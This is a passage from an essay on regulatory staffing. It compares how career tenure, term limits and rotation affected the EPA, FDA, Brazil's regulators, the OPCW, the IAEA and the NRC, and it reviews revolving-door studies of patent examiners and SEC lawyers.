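President Nixon created the EPA in 1970 by merging ten programmes from older departments. By the early 1980s it had about 10,000 employees and at least a dozen statutes to enforce, according to *What Motivates Bureaucrats?* (Golden 2000), a study of how career officials in four agencies responded to President Reagan. Reagan thought environmental rules held back the economy, and he chose Anne Gorsuch, who agreed, to run the agency. He relied on appointments, the budget and White House review of new rules rather than trying to rewrite the Clean Air Act, which was due for renewal in 1982.

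Gorsuch told Congress that she supported the cuts to her agency. The EPA's operating budget fell from $1.35 billion in 1981 to $1.04 billion in 1983, a drop of 23 per cent, and the White House asked for a further cut in 1984. White House officials also held up proposed rules, sometimes for a year, and put nothing in writing, which left career staff with little to challenge.

Gorsuch's aides drew up "hit lists" of career officials whose politics they distrusted, and transferred or demoted some of them. The Civil Service Reform Act of 1978 had made this easy. Officials who could not move to another city often had to resign. Appointees reorganised the Office of Enforcement, which pursued polluters, three times in twelve months. One of these changes abolished the office and separated its lawyers from its engineers. A former enforcement official told Golden that at least six months of work were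 lost in the upheaval, and another remembered having nothing to do while his files sat in boxes.

Tenure protection therefore kept most staff employed but didn't ensure that they could do useful work. A leader who can keep reassigning enforcement staff can reduce enforcement without dismissing them.

Golden interviewed 21 current and former senior career officials from the EPA, and almost all described cooperating. The head of the noise pollution office thought that abolishing it would have "tragic consequences", but he closed it as instructed and found every employee another post. Another disliked cost-benefit analysis but produced one on lead in petrol that the White House budget office later showed to other regulators as a model. Only one interviewee said he had openly argued with Gorsuch, and he was reassigned repeatedly, each time to a post with less responsibility.

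Golden attributes this obedience mainly to the officials' belief that their job was to advise and then carry out lawful decisions, and to fear for their careers. That belief resembles the neutral competence that never appears in Gailmard and Patty's model, where only officials with strong views become experts. Golden explains it by arguing that the EPA had tended to promote people who could build a consensus, while most of its zealots had left or stayed at lower levels. This is some evidence against the model, though it rests largely on how senior officials described themselves and their colleagues.

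The second reason is that the threat of a transfer was enough to silence most career officials at the EPA, even though defenders of tenure protection expect it to make officials speak frankly. One official blamed his colleagues for not warning Rita Lavelle, the appointee in charge of hazardous waste, before her conduct became a scandal and she went to prison.

Three lower-ranking employees behaved very differently. Hugh Kaufman, who objected to how the agency was spending its clean-up fund, gave internal documents to the *New York Times* and testified to Congress. William Sanjour helped local environmental groups, and the scientist Adrian Gross told Congress about pesticide decisions he thought were wrong. All three lost responsibilities, but Kaufman and Sanjour kept their jobs because the law protected whistle-blowers. Golden believes that the early leaks started the investigations that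 led Lavelle and Gorsuch to resign. Senior career staff mostly disapproved, and several thought Kaufman had damaged the agency's reputation as much as Gorsuch had.

The most effective resistance to improper conduct thus came from three people whose colleagues saw them as mavericks, and it also needed a Congress willing to investigate. The protection that mattered was specifically for whistleblowers. A government could in principle offer it to at-will staff too, although it would be harder to enforce.

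### The recovery under William Ruckelshaus

Gorsuch resigned in March 1983, and career staff bought all the champagne in a nearby shop. Reagan replaced her with William Ruckelshaus, who had been the EPA's first head. Ruckelshaus had the impression the president now mainly wanted the agency out of the headlines. He could choose his own team, and Congress refused further budget cuts.

Ruckelshaus made his senior staff's diaries and telephone records public, brought career officials back into meetings and promoted someone who had been on the hit lists. He told staff to enforce the law again, which most of them wanted to do. He also asked them to weigh the health risk of a pollutant against the cost of removing it. This markedly changed how the agency made decisions, but none of Golden's interviewees complained about it. One official rated relations between appointees and career staff at 1 out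 of 10 under Gorsuch, 8 under Ruckelshaus and 8.5 under Lee Thomas, who took over after Reagan's re-election.

The recovery was limited. The White House blocked Ruckelshaus's plan to reduce the pollution that causes acid rain, and some enforcement lawyers left in the mid-1980s because the Gorsuch years had worn them out. Golden could not obtain exact departure figures for the enforcement office, so her study does not show how much knowledge the office lost.

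Of the four meanings of stability, the EPA most clearly met survival, since it kept its legal existence and its statutes throughout, though not its budget. Continuity of policy broke down in 1981 and largely returned in 1983. Know-how suffered in enforcement but seems to have held up fairly well elsewhere, because most experienced staff stayed. This helps explain why Ruckelshaus could get the agency working again so quickly. But Congress, the press and a White House worried about bad publicity, rather than career staff, brought him back.

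Congress also seems not to have trusted career staff to prevent this from happening again. When it renewed the main environmental laws between 1977 and 1990, it repeatedly took discretion away from the EPA, added deadlines and let citizens sue to enforce them. These changes made it harder for a hostile administrator to relax the rules, but also harder for a well-intentioned one to set priorities.

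### Whether EPA staff obeyed or resisted

Enforcement records suggest that agency staff were less obedient than Golden's interviews indicate. Wood (1988), in *Principals, Bureaucrats, and Responsiveness in Clean Air Enforcements*, used statistical models to explain changes in how vigorously the EPA enforced air pollution rules between 1977 and 1985. He found that elected politicians have limited influence over an agency that has substantial resources and is eager to use them. Such an agency's output can even move in the opposite direction to what its superiors want.

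Wikisum's *Wood*, a set of anonymous student notes on the article, gives the sequence. The notes carry a warning that they may be inaccurate, so the table below is only a rough guide.

| Event | Clean-air monitoring and enforcement |
|---|---|
| Reagan takes office, January 1981 | Rises at once |
| New appointees take over during 1981 | Stays high for several months |
| Budget cuts begin with fiscal year 1982 | Falls |
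| Gorsuch resigns, March 1983 | Returns to 1980 levels, then keeps rising |

Wood used monthly figures because yearly ones can hide this pattern. Suppose an agency takes 100 actions a month in 1980, 110 a month for the first nine months of 1981, and 50 a month from then through 1982. The monthly averages for the three years are 100, 95 and 50, which looks like a decline that began when the new president arrived. The monthly data would show that staff did more than before until their money ran short.

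According to Wikisum, the early rise happened because staff were trying to do as much as they could before the cuts came. That is plausible, but enforcement cases take time to prepare, so some of the actions counted in early 1981 probably began under President Carter. Gorsuch did not take office until May. The rise after March 1983 is not good evidence of defiance either, because by then the head of the agency was asking for more enforcement. The best evidence comes from the months in between, when appointees were in charge and activity stayed high, but there were only a few such months.

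In Cook and Wood (1989), *Principal-Agent Models of Political Control of Bureaucracy*, the political scientist Brian Cook challenges the study's design and statistical tests. *The Principal-Agent Model and Regulatory Federalism* points out that the study covers only the national level, whereas state agencies do much of the enforcement of pollution law.

A later study by Wood seems to favour the other side. In *The Dynamics of Political Control of the Bureaucracy*, Wood and Waterman (1991) tracked the output of seven agencies under Carter and in Reagan's early years and found that all seven responded to political control. New appointees made more difference than budgets, new laws, signals from Congress or reorganisations.

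These findings conflict less than they seem to. Golden interviewed senior officials at headquarters and warns that their compliance may not have extended to lower levels or regional offices. Wood measured the air programme's output, which depended on many people Golden did not interview. Senior officials could have sincerely followed Gorsuch's orders while inspectors elsewhere worked as before. Golden lists Wood's 1988 article among the research that supports democratic control, perhaps because enforcement did eventually fall.

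The two statistical studies also address different questions. Wood and Waterman compared political tools across several agencies, and a tool that works best on average may still work slowly in one of them. The effects of appointments and budgets are also hard to separate at the EPA. Gorsuch supported the budget cuts, which deprived their opponents in Congress of an obvious ally, so part of the cuts' apparent effect was probably due to her appointment.

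Staff autonomy also depends on how much the president and Congress agree. Kim (2005), in *Political Institutions and Bureaucratic Autonomy in the U.S. Regulatory Policy Process*, studied inspections by the federal workplace safety agency and found that political control and staff autonomy can coexist. Overall enforcement followed changes in what elected politicians wanted, but staff had more discretion when those politicians disagreed. The EPA's history fits this well. Its enforcement fell when Congress and the president had both approved a smaller budget, and recovered after Congress turned against Gorsuch. Miller and Whitford likewise argue that political stalemate gives officials their independence.

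Golden's findings at the other three agencies suggest that professional training affects how staff respond to appointees. Lawyers in the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division argued with their appointed superiors far more than officials elsewhere did, and more of them left. One such argument won federal prisoners the right to soap. But once an appointee had decided, the lawyers did their best to win the case, even if they disagreed. Staff at the highway safety and food assistance agencies rarely argued at all. Most leaks at the food agency came from appointees and consultants.

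The evidence suggests that determined appointees could redirect a regulator staffed by career professionals in about a year, at least when Congress went along. The staff preserved the ability to reverse the change. It remains unclear why some agencies are harder to redirect than others. *Testing the theoretical determinants of political control* reports that researchers made little progress on this question after Wood and Waterman, probably because answering it takes so much data.

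### How the FDA built its authority

The FDA's staff had a much better opportunity than the EPA's to shape their agency. Before 1938 an American company could sell a new medicine without showing that it was safe. In 1937 a drug dissolved in a poisonous liquid killed more than 100 people, and the next year Congress required companies to submit safety evidence to the FDA before selling a new drug. If the agency did not object within 60 days, the company could normally sell the drug.

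In *Reputation and Power* (2010), Carpenter argues that career pharmacologists and doctors made this fairly modest law much stronger than its text. During the 1940s and 1950s, they developed methods for judging whether a drug was toxic. They also began to ask whether drugs worked, although the law mentioned only safety. They reasoned that a useless drug for a serious disease is dangerous because patients who take it may go without a better one.

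Carpenter distinguishes several kinds of power. Gatekeeping power, the ability to keep a product off the market, comes fairly directly from the statute. Conceptual power is the ability to shape the concepts that companies and scientists use, such as what counts as adequate evidence. A statute can't fully provide conceptual power, because that power depends on outside scientists respecting the judgement of the agency's scientists.

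The thalidomide case made the FDA famous. In September 1960 an American company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. The FDA gave the application to Frances Kelsey, a doctor and pharmacologist. She thought the safety evidence was poor and repeatedly told the company that its application was incomplete, which restarted the 60-day review period each time. The company complained to her superiors, but they supported her.

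In February 1961 Kelsey read a letter in a British medical journal that linked thalidomide to nerve damage, and she then asked for evidence that the drug was safe in pregnancy. That November, doctors abroad connected it with severe birth defects, and the company withdrew its application the following March. Thalidomide harmed more than 10,000 babies worldwide. The United States had only a few cases, which occurred because the company had already given tablets to more than 1,000 doctors to try on their patients.

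Long service cannot explain this success, because Kelsey had joined the FDA only the month before the application arrived, though she went on to stay until 2005. Her professional training was unusually relevant. As a student she had helped to investigate the 1937 poisonings, and she had later studied how a drug affected pregnant rabbits and their embryos. The agency also had a routine for sending back weak applications, and her superiors were prepared to defend her.

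Henry Welch, another career official, shows the opposite risk. He ran the FDA's antibiotics division until 1960, when he resigned after Senate investigators revealed that he had earned more than $280,000 from medical journals that depended on drug companies for income. His professional standing and long career had not kept him independent of the industry, and may even have made him more valuable to it.

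### How far the FDA's power rested on the 1962 law

Senator Estes Kefauver had been investigating the drug industry, mainly over its prices, since 1959, and by the summer of 1962 his bill had lost much of its strength. In July the *Washington Post* told Kelsey's story. In October Congress unanimously passed a stronger law. It ended automatic approval, required companies to prove with well-controlled studies that a new drug worked, and gave the FDA authority over experiments on patients.

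In Carpenter's account, career officials had already prepared much of what this law authorised, so it is hard to treat the law as the sole source of the FDA's power. Staff had been considering drugs' effectiveness for years, and the agency published draft rules for human trials in August 1962, two months before the law passed. The final rules, issued in 1963, divided trials into the three phases that companies still follow.

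But the FDA needed legal power as well as its reputation to remove ineffective drugs, because few companies would have given up a profitable medicine without a legal order, however much they respected the agency's scientists. The FDA had approved thousands of drugs since 1938 without a test of effectiveness. At its request, the National Academy of Sciences had outside panels review them between 1966 and 1969. Companies went to court to protect products that the panels judged ineffective, but the Supreme Court upheld the agency's approach in 1973. By 1984 the FDA had found more than 1,000 of about 3,400 products ineffective.

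Both explanations are therefore partly right, and they depend on each other. The 1938 law gave Kelsey an application she could refuse, trained staff knew when to refuse it, and the public reaction gave Congress a reason to strengthen the law. Luck also played a part, since the company might well have won approval first if the birth defects had come to light two years later.

### The FDA from the 1980s to 2024

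The FDA has survived and kept much of its know-how, but its policy has changed a great deal. In the late 1980s people with AIDS protested that patients were dying because reviews were slow, and the agency created faster routes to approval. In 1992 Congress let it charge companies fees, which paid for more reviewers but came with review deadlines. By the early 2020s fees supplied nearly half its budget. Large policy changes like these can happen under long-serving officials. Janet Woodcock, a career official, led the FDA's drug centre for most of the period from 1994 to 2021, while the new system took shape.

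The FDA's resistance to politicians has been uneven. In 2004 its leaders refused to let pharmacies sell a morning-after pill without a prescription, against the advice of the agency's reviewers and an outside committee. In 2011 the health secretary overruled the FDA when it wanted to remove the remaining age limit on sales without a prescription. But in October 2020, when the White House objected to a requirement for two months of safety data on Covid-19 vaccines, the agency published the standard anyway and the White House gave way. The main vaccine makers had already publicly promised not to seek approval too early. Career staff had the same legal position in all three disputes, so the outcomes probably depended more on their allies and on how closely the public was watching.

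The FDA's independence from industry is also open to question. In 2021 it approved Aduhelm, a drug for Alzheimer's disease, although none of its outside advisers had judged the main trial evidence sufficient and its statistical reviewers had objected. Three advisers resigned. A congressional inquiry later criticised the agency for working unusually closely with the manufacturer. Career officials had supported the approval, so more protection from political appointees would not have prevented it. However, patients had no good treatment, and the law allowed approval based on a measure that might predict a benefit.

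### Brazil's regulators before and after 2004

Brazil comes closer to a before-and-after test, because it created its regulators before it created career posts to staff them. From 1996 to 2001 the federal government set up agencies for electricity, telecommunications, oil, medicines, health insurance, water, transport and film. Presidents nominated the directors, and the Senate confirmed them for fixed terms. Much of the staff came from ministries and state companies or worked on temporary contracts, and the agencies' leaders could appoint and dismiss others at will.

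A law passed in 2000 would have let Brazil's agencies hire permanent staff under the same employment rules as private firms. The Supreme Court suspended that part of the law later that year, reasoning that officials who inspect companies and impose penalties need the job security of civil servants. The agencies kept relying on temporary staff while the government looked for another solution.

Law 10,871, which Brazil's Congress passed in May 2004, created permanent careers for regulatory specialists, technicians and administrators. Recruits had to pass a competitive public examination and could gain tenure after three years of probation. The law also barred them from most other professional work. Because it introduced merit selection, tenure and full-time service together, it is almost impossible to tell which of them caused any later improvement.

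The law's clearest effect was that staff no longer had to leave when a temporary contract ran out. Permanent staff could stay and pass on what they knew, but resignations continued. Brazil fills many public posts by examination, so a young specialist who has passed one can sit another for a better-paid career, such as tax inspection. Posts can also stay empty for years, because the government decides when an agency may hold examinations.

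Staff also gained limited autonomy, because a director who disliked an engineer's finding could no longer let the engineer's contract lapse. But directors still made the final decisions, and the 2004 law did not change how presidents chose directors. Presidents could leave board seats vacant, and the finance authorities could freeze an agency's spending, including money it had collected in fees. Brazil thus illustrates Trillas and Montoya's point that independence in law can differ from independence in practice.

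Political interference therefore persisted but moved towards the top of the agencies. In 2003, before the new careers existed, the government clashed with the telecommunications regulator over telephone charges, and the regulator's president lost his position the following January. The civil aviation agency, which began work in 2006, after the reform, had similar trouble. Two air crashes in 2006 and 2007 killed more than 350 people, and critics accused the government of choosing the agency's directors for their political connections. Their fixed terms prevented the government from dismissing them, but they resigned under pressure. In 2012 federal police arrested directors of the water and aviation agencies in an investigation into the sale of official opinions.

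In 2019 Brazil's Congress passed another law that set stricter qualifications for directors and gave them nonrenewable five-year terms. Fifteen years after the career reform, legislators evidently still saw the way leaders were chosen as a weakness.

Anvisa, the medicines regulator, provides the best evidence that Brazil's agencies could resist a president. In January 2021 it authorised the country's first Covid-19 vaccines, including one that President Bolsonaro had repeatedly disparaged. When it approved a vaccine for young children that December, Bolsonaro said he wanted to publish the names of the officials responsible. The agency's head, whom Bolsonaro had nominated, publicly defended its work. He had a fixed term and the staff had tenure, so the episode supports protecting both, but it doesn't show whether either protection would have been enough alone.

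All the agencies founded between 1996 and 2001 still exist, but the career law explains little of that, since none had closed before it either. The law probably did more to preserve know-how. This is uncertain, because it applied to all the federal regulators at about the same time, soon after a change of government and while the agencies were still young. They might have become more experienced and settled anyway. Researchers could learn more by comparing agencies that filled their new posts quickly with others that had to wait.

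### The limits of three chosen cases

A single case can disprove a sweeping claim. The EPA had career staff in 1981 and its enforcement still fell sharply, so career staff do not guarantee policy continuity. Kelsey was new to the FDA when she held back thalidomide, so a regulator does not always need long-serving officials to resist pressure from a company. Cases can also reveal mechanisms that don't show up in statistics. At the EPA, for example, repeated reorganisations stopped lawyers from working even though they still had jobs.

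Case studies cannot show how common any of this is, and these three are not typical. Historians write about thalidomide because Kelsey's caution proved right. Suppose ten reviewers each delay a different drug, and one drug proves dangerous while the other nine would have helped patients. The reviewer who delayed the dangerous drug becomes a hero, but the patients who went without the other nine are hard to identify and rarely appear in histories. Judging the FDA's staff fairly would require a record of the useful drugs they held back as well as the harmful ones they stopped.

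All three histories also cover agencies that survived, whereas most of the agencies in Lewis's study closed. Congress abolished the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1995, despite its long-serving officials and legal protection. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated air fares, closed in 1985, after economists and some of its own leaders concluded that passengers would be better off without it. If the case studies covered these two agencies instead of the EPA and the FDA, career staff would seem much less likely to make institutions last, although closing a regulator that is no longer needed is not necessarily a failure.

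In each case, several possible causes also changed together. The EPA got a new head, a friendlier Congress and a more cautious White House within a few months. Golden's comparison of Gorsuch and Ruckelshaus suggests that leadership made much of the difference, because most of the senior career staff were the same under both. But it cannot show how the agency would have fared with other staff. To test that, researchers would need two similar regulators under equally hostile leaders, one with career staff and one without, and such pairs are hard to find within the US federal government.

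## Whether limited terms and rotation work better than long service

Long service can harm a regulator as well as help it. Officials who deal with the same firms for decades may come to see the rules as the firms do. Long-serving officials may also keep using methods that suited an older problem, and their technical skills may fall behind the industry's. One remedy is to make nearly everyone leave after a few years, and two international inspectorates have tried versions of this. Another is to keep officials but move them regularly between the firms they inspect, as the US nuclear regulator does.

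### The seven-year limit at the OPCW

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) checks that countries obey the treaty banning these weapons. According to a decision by its member states (OPCW, 2003), a staff regulation of July 1999 made it a "non-career organisation" and limited total service to seven years, with some exceptions. The limit covers nearly all professional staff, but not translators, interpreters or the "General Service" grades, which include clerical and support staff (Gordon and Ward Neiman, 2023, *Report by the Co-Facilitators on the Tenure Policy*). Staff in these exempt groups can therefore serve for longer, even in a non-career organisation.

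An agency with a strict term limit loses institutional memory quickly. If recruits arrive at a steady rate and all serve seven years, the average inspector has three and a half years' experience. Five years after a difficult inspection, about 29 per cent of the people who handled it are still there, and after seven years they have all left. In the earlier example of an agency that loses 10 per cent of its staff at random each year, 59 per cent remained after five years.

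Member states have made exceptions repeatedly. They gave the director-general power to extend some contracts beyond seven years, amended that power in 2006, and in 2011 prolonged it to April 2016 for verification and inspection work. The text of the 2011 decision, from the OPCW, still called it "a one-time measure". In 2014 OPCW member states agreed to let former inspectors return for up to three years after a year away. They have renewed that arrangement four times and added two others:

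| Exception | Extra service allowed | Limit on numbers | Next review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rehired inspectors, since 2014 | Up to 3 years, after a break | 20% of inspector posts | 2026 |
| Contract extensions, since 2023 | Up to 3 years, one year at a time | 10 posts | After three years |
| Other rehired staff, since 2025 | A second seven-year term, normally after 3 years away | 20 posts | 2027 |

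The reasons they gave amount to an admission that the limit reduces the inspectorate's expertise. In 2017 the OPCW's executive council described rehiring as "a critical requirement to ensure continuity" in the inspectorate. In the decision that created the contract extensions (OPCW, 2023), member states accepted that the tenure policy might prevent staff from doing their work as well as possible. *Rehiring of Inspectors* (OPCW, 2024) reports that 35 inspectors reached the end of their regular terms in 2023, 21 of them team leaders. The pandemic had left junior inspectors with fewer chances to gain field experience, so the organisation lost many of its team leaders when their likely successors were short of practice.

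These documents show what member states came to believe, but they do not measure whether inspections got worse. Governments negotiated the wording, relying partly on information from the OPCW's secretariat, whose managers would gain flexibility from a looser rule. The exceptions are also narrow. Managers may rehire an inspector only if no other qualified candidate with relevant experience is available, and OPCW (2025), the decision on second terms, allows each person to return under it only once.

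The OPCW has also lasted despite the limit. By 2023 its inspectors had verified the destruction of all the chemical weapons that member states had declared, and the organisation had taken on new work, such as investigating chemical attacks in Syria. Huntington treats surviving a change of purpose as one sign that an organisation has become an institution. The treaty's nearly universal membership probably did more for the OPCW's survival than any staffing rule, but the OPCW's record is hard to reconcile with the claim that an inspectorate needs a long-serving professional staff to endure.

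### How the IAEA keeps experienced inspectors

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Its statute requires it to keep permanent staff "to a minimum". JIU (2012), a review by the UN system's Joint Inspection Unit, describes how the agency applies this rule. Professionals normally serve five years, or seven in exceptional cases. The director general can then grant a long-term appointment if the post needs continuity, the person's work is excellent, and their skills will remain useful to the agency. These appointments last five years and can be renewed until retirement. A panel considers candidates twice a year, and the director general approved about 20 to 25 after each meeting.

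Under an informal guideline, no more than 40 per cent of fixed-term professionals should hold long-term appointments. The share in October 2011 was 39.5 per cent, but the agency distributed these appointments very unevenly. In the Department of Safeguards, which employs the inspectors, 54 per cent of 419 professionals held long-term appointments. In the departments for nuclear energy, science, safety and technical cooperation, the figure was 18 per cent of 145. The agency thus kept its most experienced people where knowledge of past inspections is probably most valuable, while its formal policy was still short service.

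Rotation therefore removed few people. In 2011 contracts expired for 2.1 per cent of the agency's fixed-term professionals and another 1.5 per cent resigned, so even if every resignation was due to the policy, it removed at most 3.6 per cent. Another 5.1 per cent retired. More recent figures are similar. IAEA's *Staffing of the Agency's Secretariat* (2025) forecasts that 277 of its 1,136 regular professionals will reach retirement age within seven years, and that 83 will leave because they already hold a final contract. The forecast understates rotation because it excludes people whose managers will later refuse them another contract.

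The agency's long-serving inspectors also created a risk that many would retire at once. The Arms Control Association's *GAO Calls for IAEA Improvements* reports a warning by the US Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, that the IAEA stood to lose more than half of its senior inspectors within five years because staff had to retire at 62.

The IAEA's system also has problems that a uniform limit avoids. Officials told the Joint Inspection Unit about two equally competent colleagues when the agency needed both. Because of the quota, one got a long-term appointment and the other had to leave, and nobody gave a convincing reason for the choice. Letting managers decide who stays may discourage inspectors from raising unwelcome findings in the years before the decision, though the review has no evidence on this.

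Pierre Goldschmidt, a former head of the safeguards department, proposed a different arrangement in a paper for the Carnegie Endowment (2010). New recruits could choose an open-ended contract after a year's probation, and the agency could end it at any time with a set period of notice. This would allow long service without strong tenure protection, so it might keep specialists who cannot risk unemployment after five years, but it would give an inspector under pressure little legal defence. The IAEA still applies its rotation policy in a job advertisement, *Nuclear Safeguards Inspector (P3)* (2025), which also requires six months of initial training, a tenth of a normal five-year tour.

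Experienced IAEA inspectors did not discover Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme until after the 1991 Gulf War, even though part of it was run at a site they had been visiting regularly. This failure is weak evidence for shorter terms, because new inspectors would probably have missed the programme too. Member states had designed the inspection system to concentrate on material that governments declared, and had given inspectors little power to look elsewhere.

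The two inspectorates inspect different things under different treaties, so neither provides a clear test of limited terms. But both began with a principle of short service and then found ways to keep or bring back some experienced people, especially in inspection. Seven years therefore seems too short for some inspection posts, even if it suits many others.

### Why member states wanted the limits

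Governments had a reason to limit terms at the IAEA that national regulators mostly lack, because they share its posts among countries. In June 2025 the IAEA had 180 member states and 1,335 regular professional posts, but only 108 of the states had a national in one. If everyone stayed for 28 years, about 48 posts would fall vacant each year, compared with about 190 under seven-year terms. In 2023 the member states asked the director general to use retirements and rotation to recruit more people from developing and under-represented countries.

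The same concern slowed reform at the OPCW. Gordon and Ward Neiman, the ambassadors who led the talks in 2023, found that the vast majority of delegations supported modest changes to the limit. Some opposed letting former staff return, fearing it would further disadvantage under-represented regions. The ambassadors dropped that proposal to get agreement on contract extensions. Sixteen months later the executive council accepted a version of the proposal, capped at 20 posts and with an instruction to consider geographical balance.

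The Joint Inspection Unit's review lists further benefits at the IAEA. Recruits bring recent experience from laboratories and nuclear plants, which keeps the staff as technically qualified as their counterparts in national bodies. Former staff take what they have learned home. The agency can also change its mix of specialists as its programme changes, and it can let some weak performers' contracts end, avoiding the slow dismissals that OPM complains about in the United States.

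Limited terms may save a little money. IAEA officials compared employing one person for 14 years with employing two people for seven years each. They estimated that employing two people added €74,000 in costs but saved €150,000, a net saving of €76,000, or about €5,400 a year. That would not pay for much lost work while the second person learned the job.

The review does not list preventing capture among the benefits of term limits. This suggests that the limits serve mainly to share posts and refresh skills, though the founders may have had other aims. Term limits may even create a risk of capture by governments. The countries that an inspectorate oversees also employ many of the experts it recruits, and an inspector who must leave after seven years may need a job in a ministry or state laboratory at home. That gives the inspector a reason not to embarrass that government. An inspector with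 a settled career inside the organisation would depend less on outside employers.

### Short postings within a long career

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission limits how long inspectors stay at one plant but not how long they work for the agency, whereas a limit on employment would restrict both. It generally stations at least two "resident inspectors" at each operating nuclear power plant. They live nearby, walk through the plant on working days, follow maintenance and tests, and can respond quickly when something goes wrong. Inspectors may normally spend no more than seven years at one plant. They then move to another plant, a regional office or headquarters, and keep the same career, pension and job protection.

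A simple calculation, with invented careers of 28 years, shows the difference. It assumes that staff are spread evenly across all stages of service.

| Arrangement | Average time at the regulator | Average time at the same plant |
|---|---|---|
| Long career, no rotation | 14 years | 14 years |
| Long career, seven-year postings | 14 years | 3.5 years |
| Seven-year limit on employment | 3.5 years | 3.5 years |

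Rotation within a career limits familiarity as much as the seven-year limit on employment does, but keeps four times as much experience. An inspector who has worked at three other plants can also recognise that a practice the managers call normal is unusual. And because the inspector will still have a job when the posting ends, an offer from the plant's owner is less important.

Some knowledge is still lost each time an inspector moves. A new resident inspector understands reactors but doesn't know about this plant's leaking valve or its history of skipped repairs. The commission can reduce the loss by replacing a plant's inspectors at different times, so that one of them always knows the plant. Repeated moves are also hard on families and may lead some good inspectors to quit. Rotating inspectors between plants differs from moving senior executives between agencies because the inspectors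 stay in the same organisation, and Lewis linked experience within one organisation to better results.

Rotating inspectors cannot make up for their failure to understand what they see. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that leaking boric acid had eaten through the reactor's steel lid, leaving only a thin inner lining. The commission's inspectors had known about acid deposits there but had not understood how dangerous the corrosion might become. More training would probably have helped more than changing the length of their postings.

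### What happens when inspectors know the firm

The best evidence for rotation comes from private auditors rather than regulators. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) studied nearly 17,000 audits of factories supplying multinational companies. The auditors checked working hours, wages, child labour, fire safety and similar matters. The study used statistical models to identify which features of an audit team were associated with more or fewer reported violations.

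Teams reported fewer violations when one of their members had audited the factory before, and also when their members had less experience or less training. Comparing only "new" with "old" auditors would miss both effects, because familiarity with a factory was associated with fewer reported violations and auditing experience with more. On these results, the best team would be made up of experienced auditors visiting that factory for the first time, which is roughly what rotation within a career provides.

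A factory might have fewer violations on a second visit because its managers had fixed the problems found on the first. The researchers allowed for a factory's earlier audits, which makes this explanation less likely but does not rule it out, since companies do not choose at random which auditor returns. Reported violations are also an imperfect measure of audit quality, because a new auditor could report trivial or mistaken ones. Private auditors, unlike public inspectors, depend on winning business. Teams found fewer violations when the factory paid for the audit, so some of the leniency may come from commercial pressure.

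The study does not support a short limit on employment. If the effect of experience carries over to regulators, forcing all inspectors out after a few years would lose some of the benefit of using unfamiliar inspectors, because those inspectors would be less experienced.

### What happens when officials want an outside job

Officials can also be lenient toward firms they hardly know if they hope to work there. Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018), in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, looked for such leniency among examiners at the US Patent and Trademark Office, who decide whether an invention is new enough to deserve a patent. Many who leave join law firms that file applications for inventors, so researchers can examine how they treated a firm's applications before it hired them.

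Tabakovic and Wollmann found that patent examiners granted significantly more patents to their future employers. They compared how often an examiner granted applications from the firm that later hired her with how often she granted applications overall, and with how often other examiners granted that firm's applications. The second comparison helps separate favouritism from the possibility that the firm filed better applications. Much of the leniency extended to other firms that might have hired the examiners, and it was strongest in years when firms were recruiting. The resulting patents also received fewer citations from later patents, a sign of lower quality.

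The study gives fairly strong evidence that the prospect of outside jobs can bias official decisions. Leniency rose when firms had vacancies, and it extended to firms that never hired the examiner. Neither pattern is easily explained by examiners sincerely admiring a firm's work and later choosing to join it. The examiners were career civil servants, so tenure protection and merit selection had not removed the temptation.

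Securities lawyers behaved differently. In *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes*, deHaan, Kedia and colleagues (2015) traced the careers of 336 SEC lawyers who worked on 284 civil cases about misleading accounts between 1990 and 2007. They measured toughness by the damages collected relative to investors' losses, whether criminal proceedings followed, and whether the SEC named the chief executive as a defendant. They compared cases by whether the lawyers later joined private law firms.

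If lawyers were courting future employers by going easy on defendants, those who left should have produced weaker results. Overall, the researchers found little sign of this, and their evidence fitted better with lawyers using tough cases to show their skill. They did find some hints of leniency in smaller groups, such as lawyers based in Washington. The study covers only cases that the SEC had already filed, so it would miss a lawyer who did a favour by persuading colleagues not to sue. More talented lawyers may also both win larger penalties and get better job offers, which would hide some leniency.

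The two results can both be right, because the outside employers reward different behaviour. A law firm that defends companies against the SEC wants lawyers who can build a strong case, and a public courtroom victory is good evidence of that skill. A patent firm gains when an examiner approves its applications, and outsiders can't easily tell a generous decision from a correct one. Examiners also decide largely on their own, whereas a trial lawyer works with colleagues before a judge. The prospect of an outside job is therefore most dangerous where the firm under review is also the likely employer, one official has wide discretion, and leniency is hard to see.

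### Does short service reduce capture?

Neither study compares short contracts with long careers, since both follow career employees. They do help to show what the answer depends on. A purely self-interested official will favour a firm when

L × g × J > d × C

L is the chance that the official leaves for the industry, g is how much a favour raises the chance of an offer, and J is what the offer is worth. The possible loss depends on d, the chance that someone discovers the favour, and C, the pay and pension the official would then lose.

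Suppose that doing a company a favour makes an official 10 percentage points more likely to get a job offer worth $200,000, but carries a 5 per cent chance of discovery, which would forfeit the official's remaining government pay and pension. An official who is certain to leave next year and has $100,000 of pay left expects to gain $20,000 and lose $5,000. An official who has a 20 per cent chance of leaving and $1 million of pay and pension left expects to gain $4,000 and lose $50,000. On these invented figures, only the short-term official has a reason to do the favour.

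The SEC study suggests that g is sometimes negative, because employers prefer someone known for rigour. In that case, the same calculation implies that officials who are about to leave are the toughest. Some people on short terms, such as a professor returning to a university, don't want to join the industry. Others have a guaranteed job at a firm, so they need not compete for an offer, but they may be loyal to that firm from the first day. The same problem affects industry specialists on short tours in AI oversight.

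The formula leaves out capture that happens without a job offer, when officials who deal with the same firm for years slowly become more lenient. Long service can also give a corrupt official more to sell, as Henry Welch's case at the FDA suggests.

On this evidence, short employment is a poor general defence against capture. It limits officials' familiarity with the firms they oversee, but it sends every official into the job market after a few years, and leniency hurts their job prospects only in some occupations. Rotation within a career limits familiarity without forcing them to look for new jobs, so it is the better choice where a regulator oversees enough firms to move people between. A regulator with only three or four firms would soon run out of new postings, but it could still change the lead inspector while keeping the rest of the team, or have someone from another team review the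 findings.

Rules on later jobs can also discourage officials from doing favours for firms that might hire them. US law, for example, bars a bank's senior government examiner from taking a paid job there for a year after leaving the regulator. The wait makes such a job less valuable as a reward. But it also makes the public job less attractive to specialists who need to return to the industry, and a regulator that already pays less than the firms it oversees may have to raise its pay to keep recruiting them.

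## Whether a government can undo career protections: the United States in 2025 and 2026

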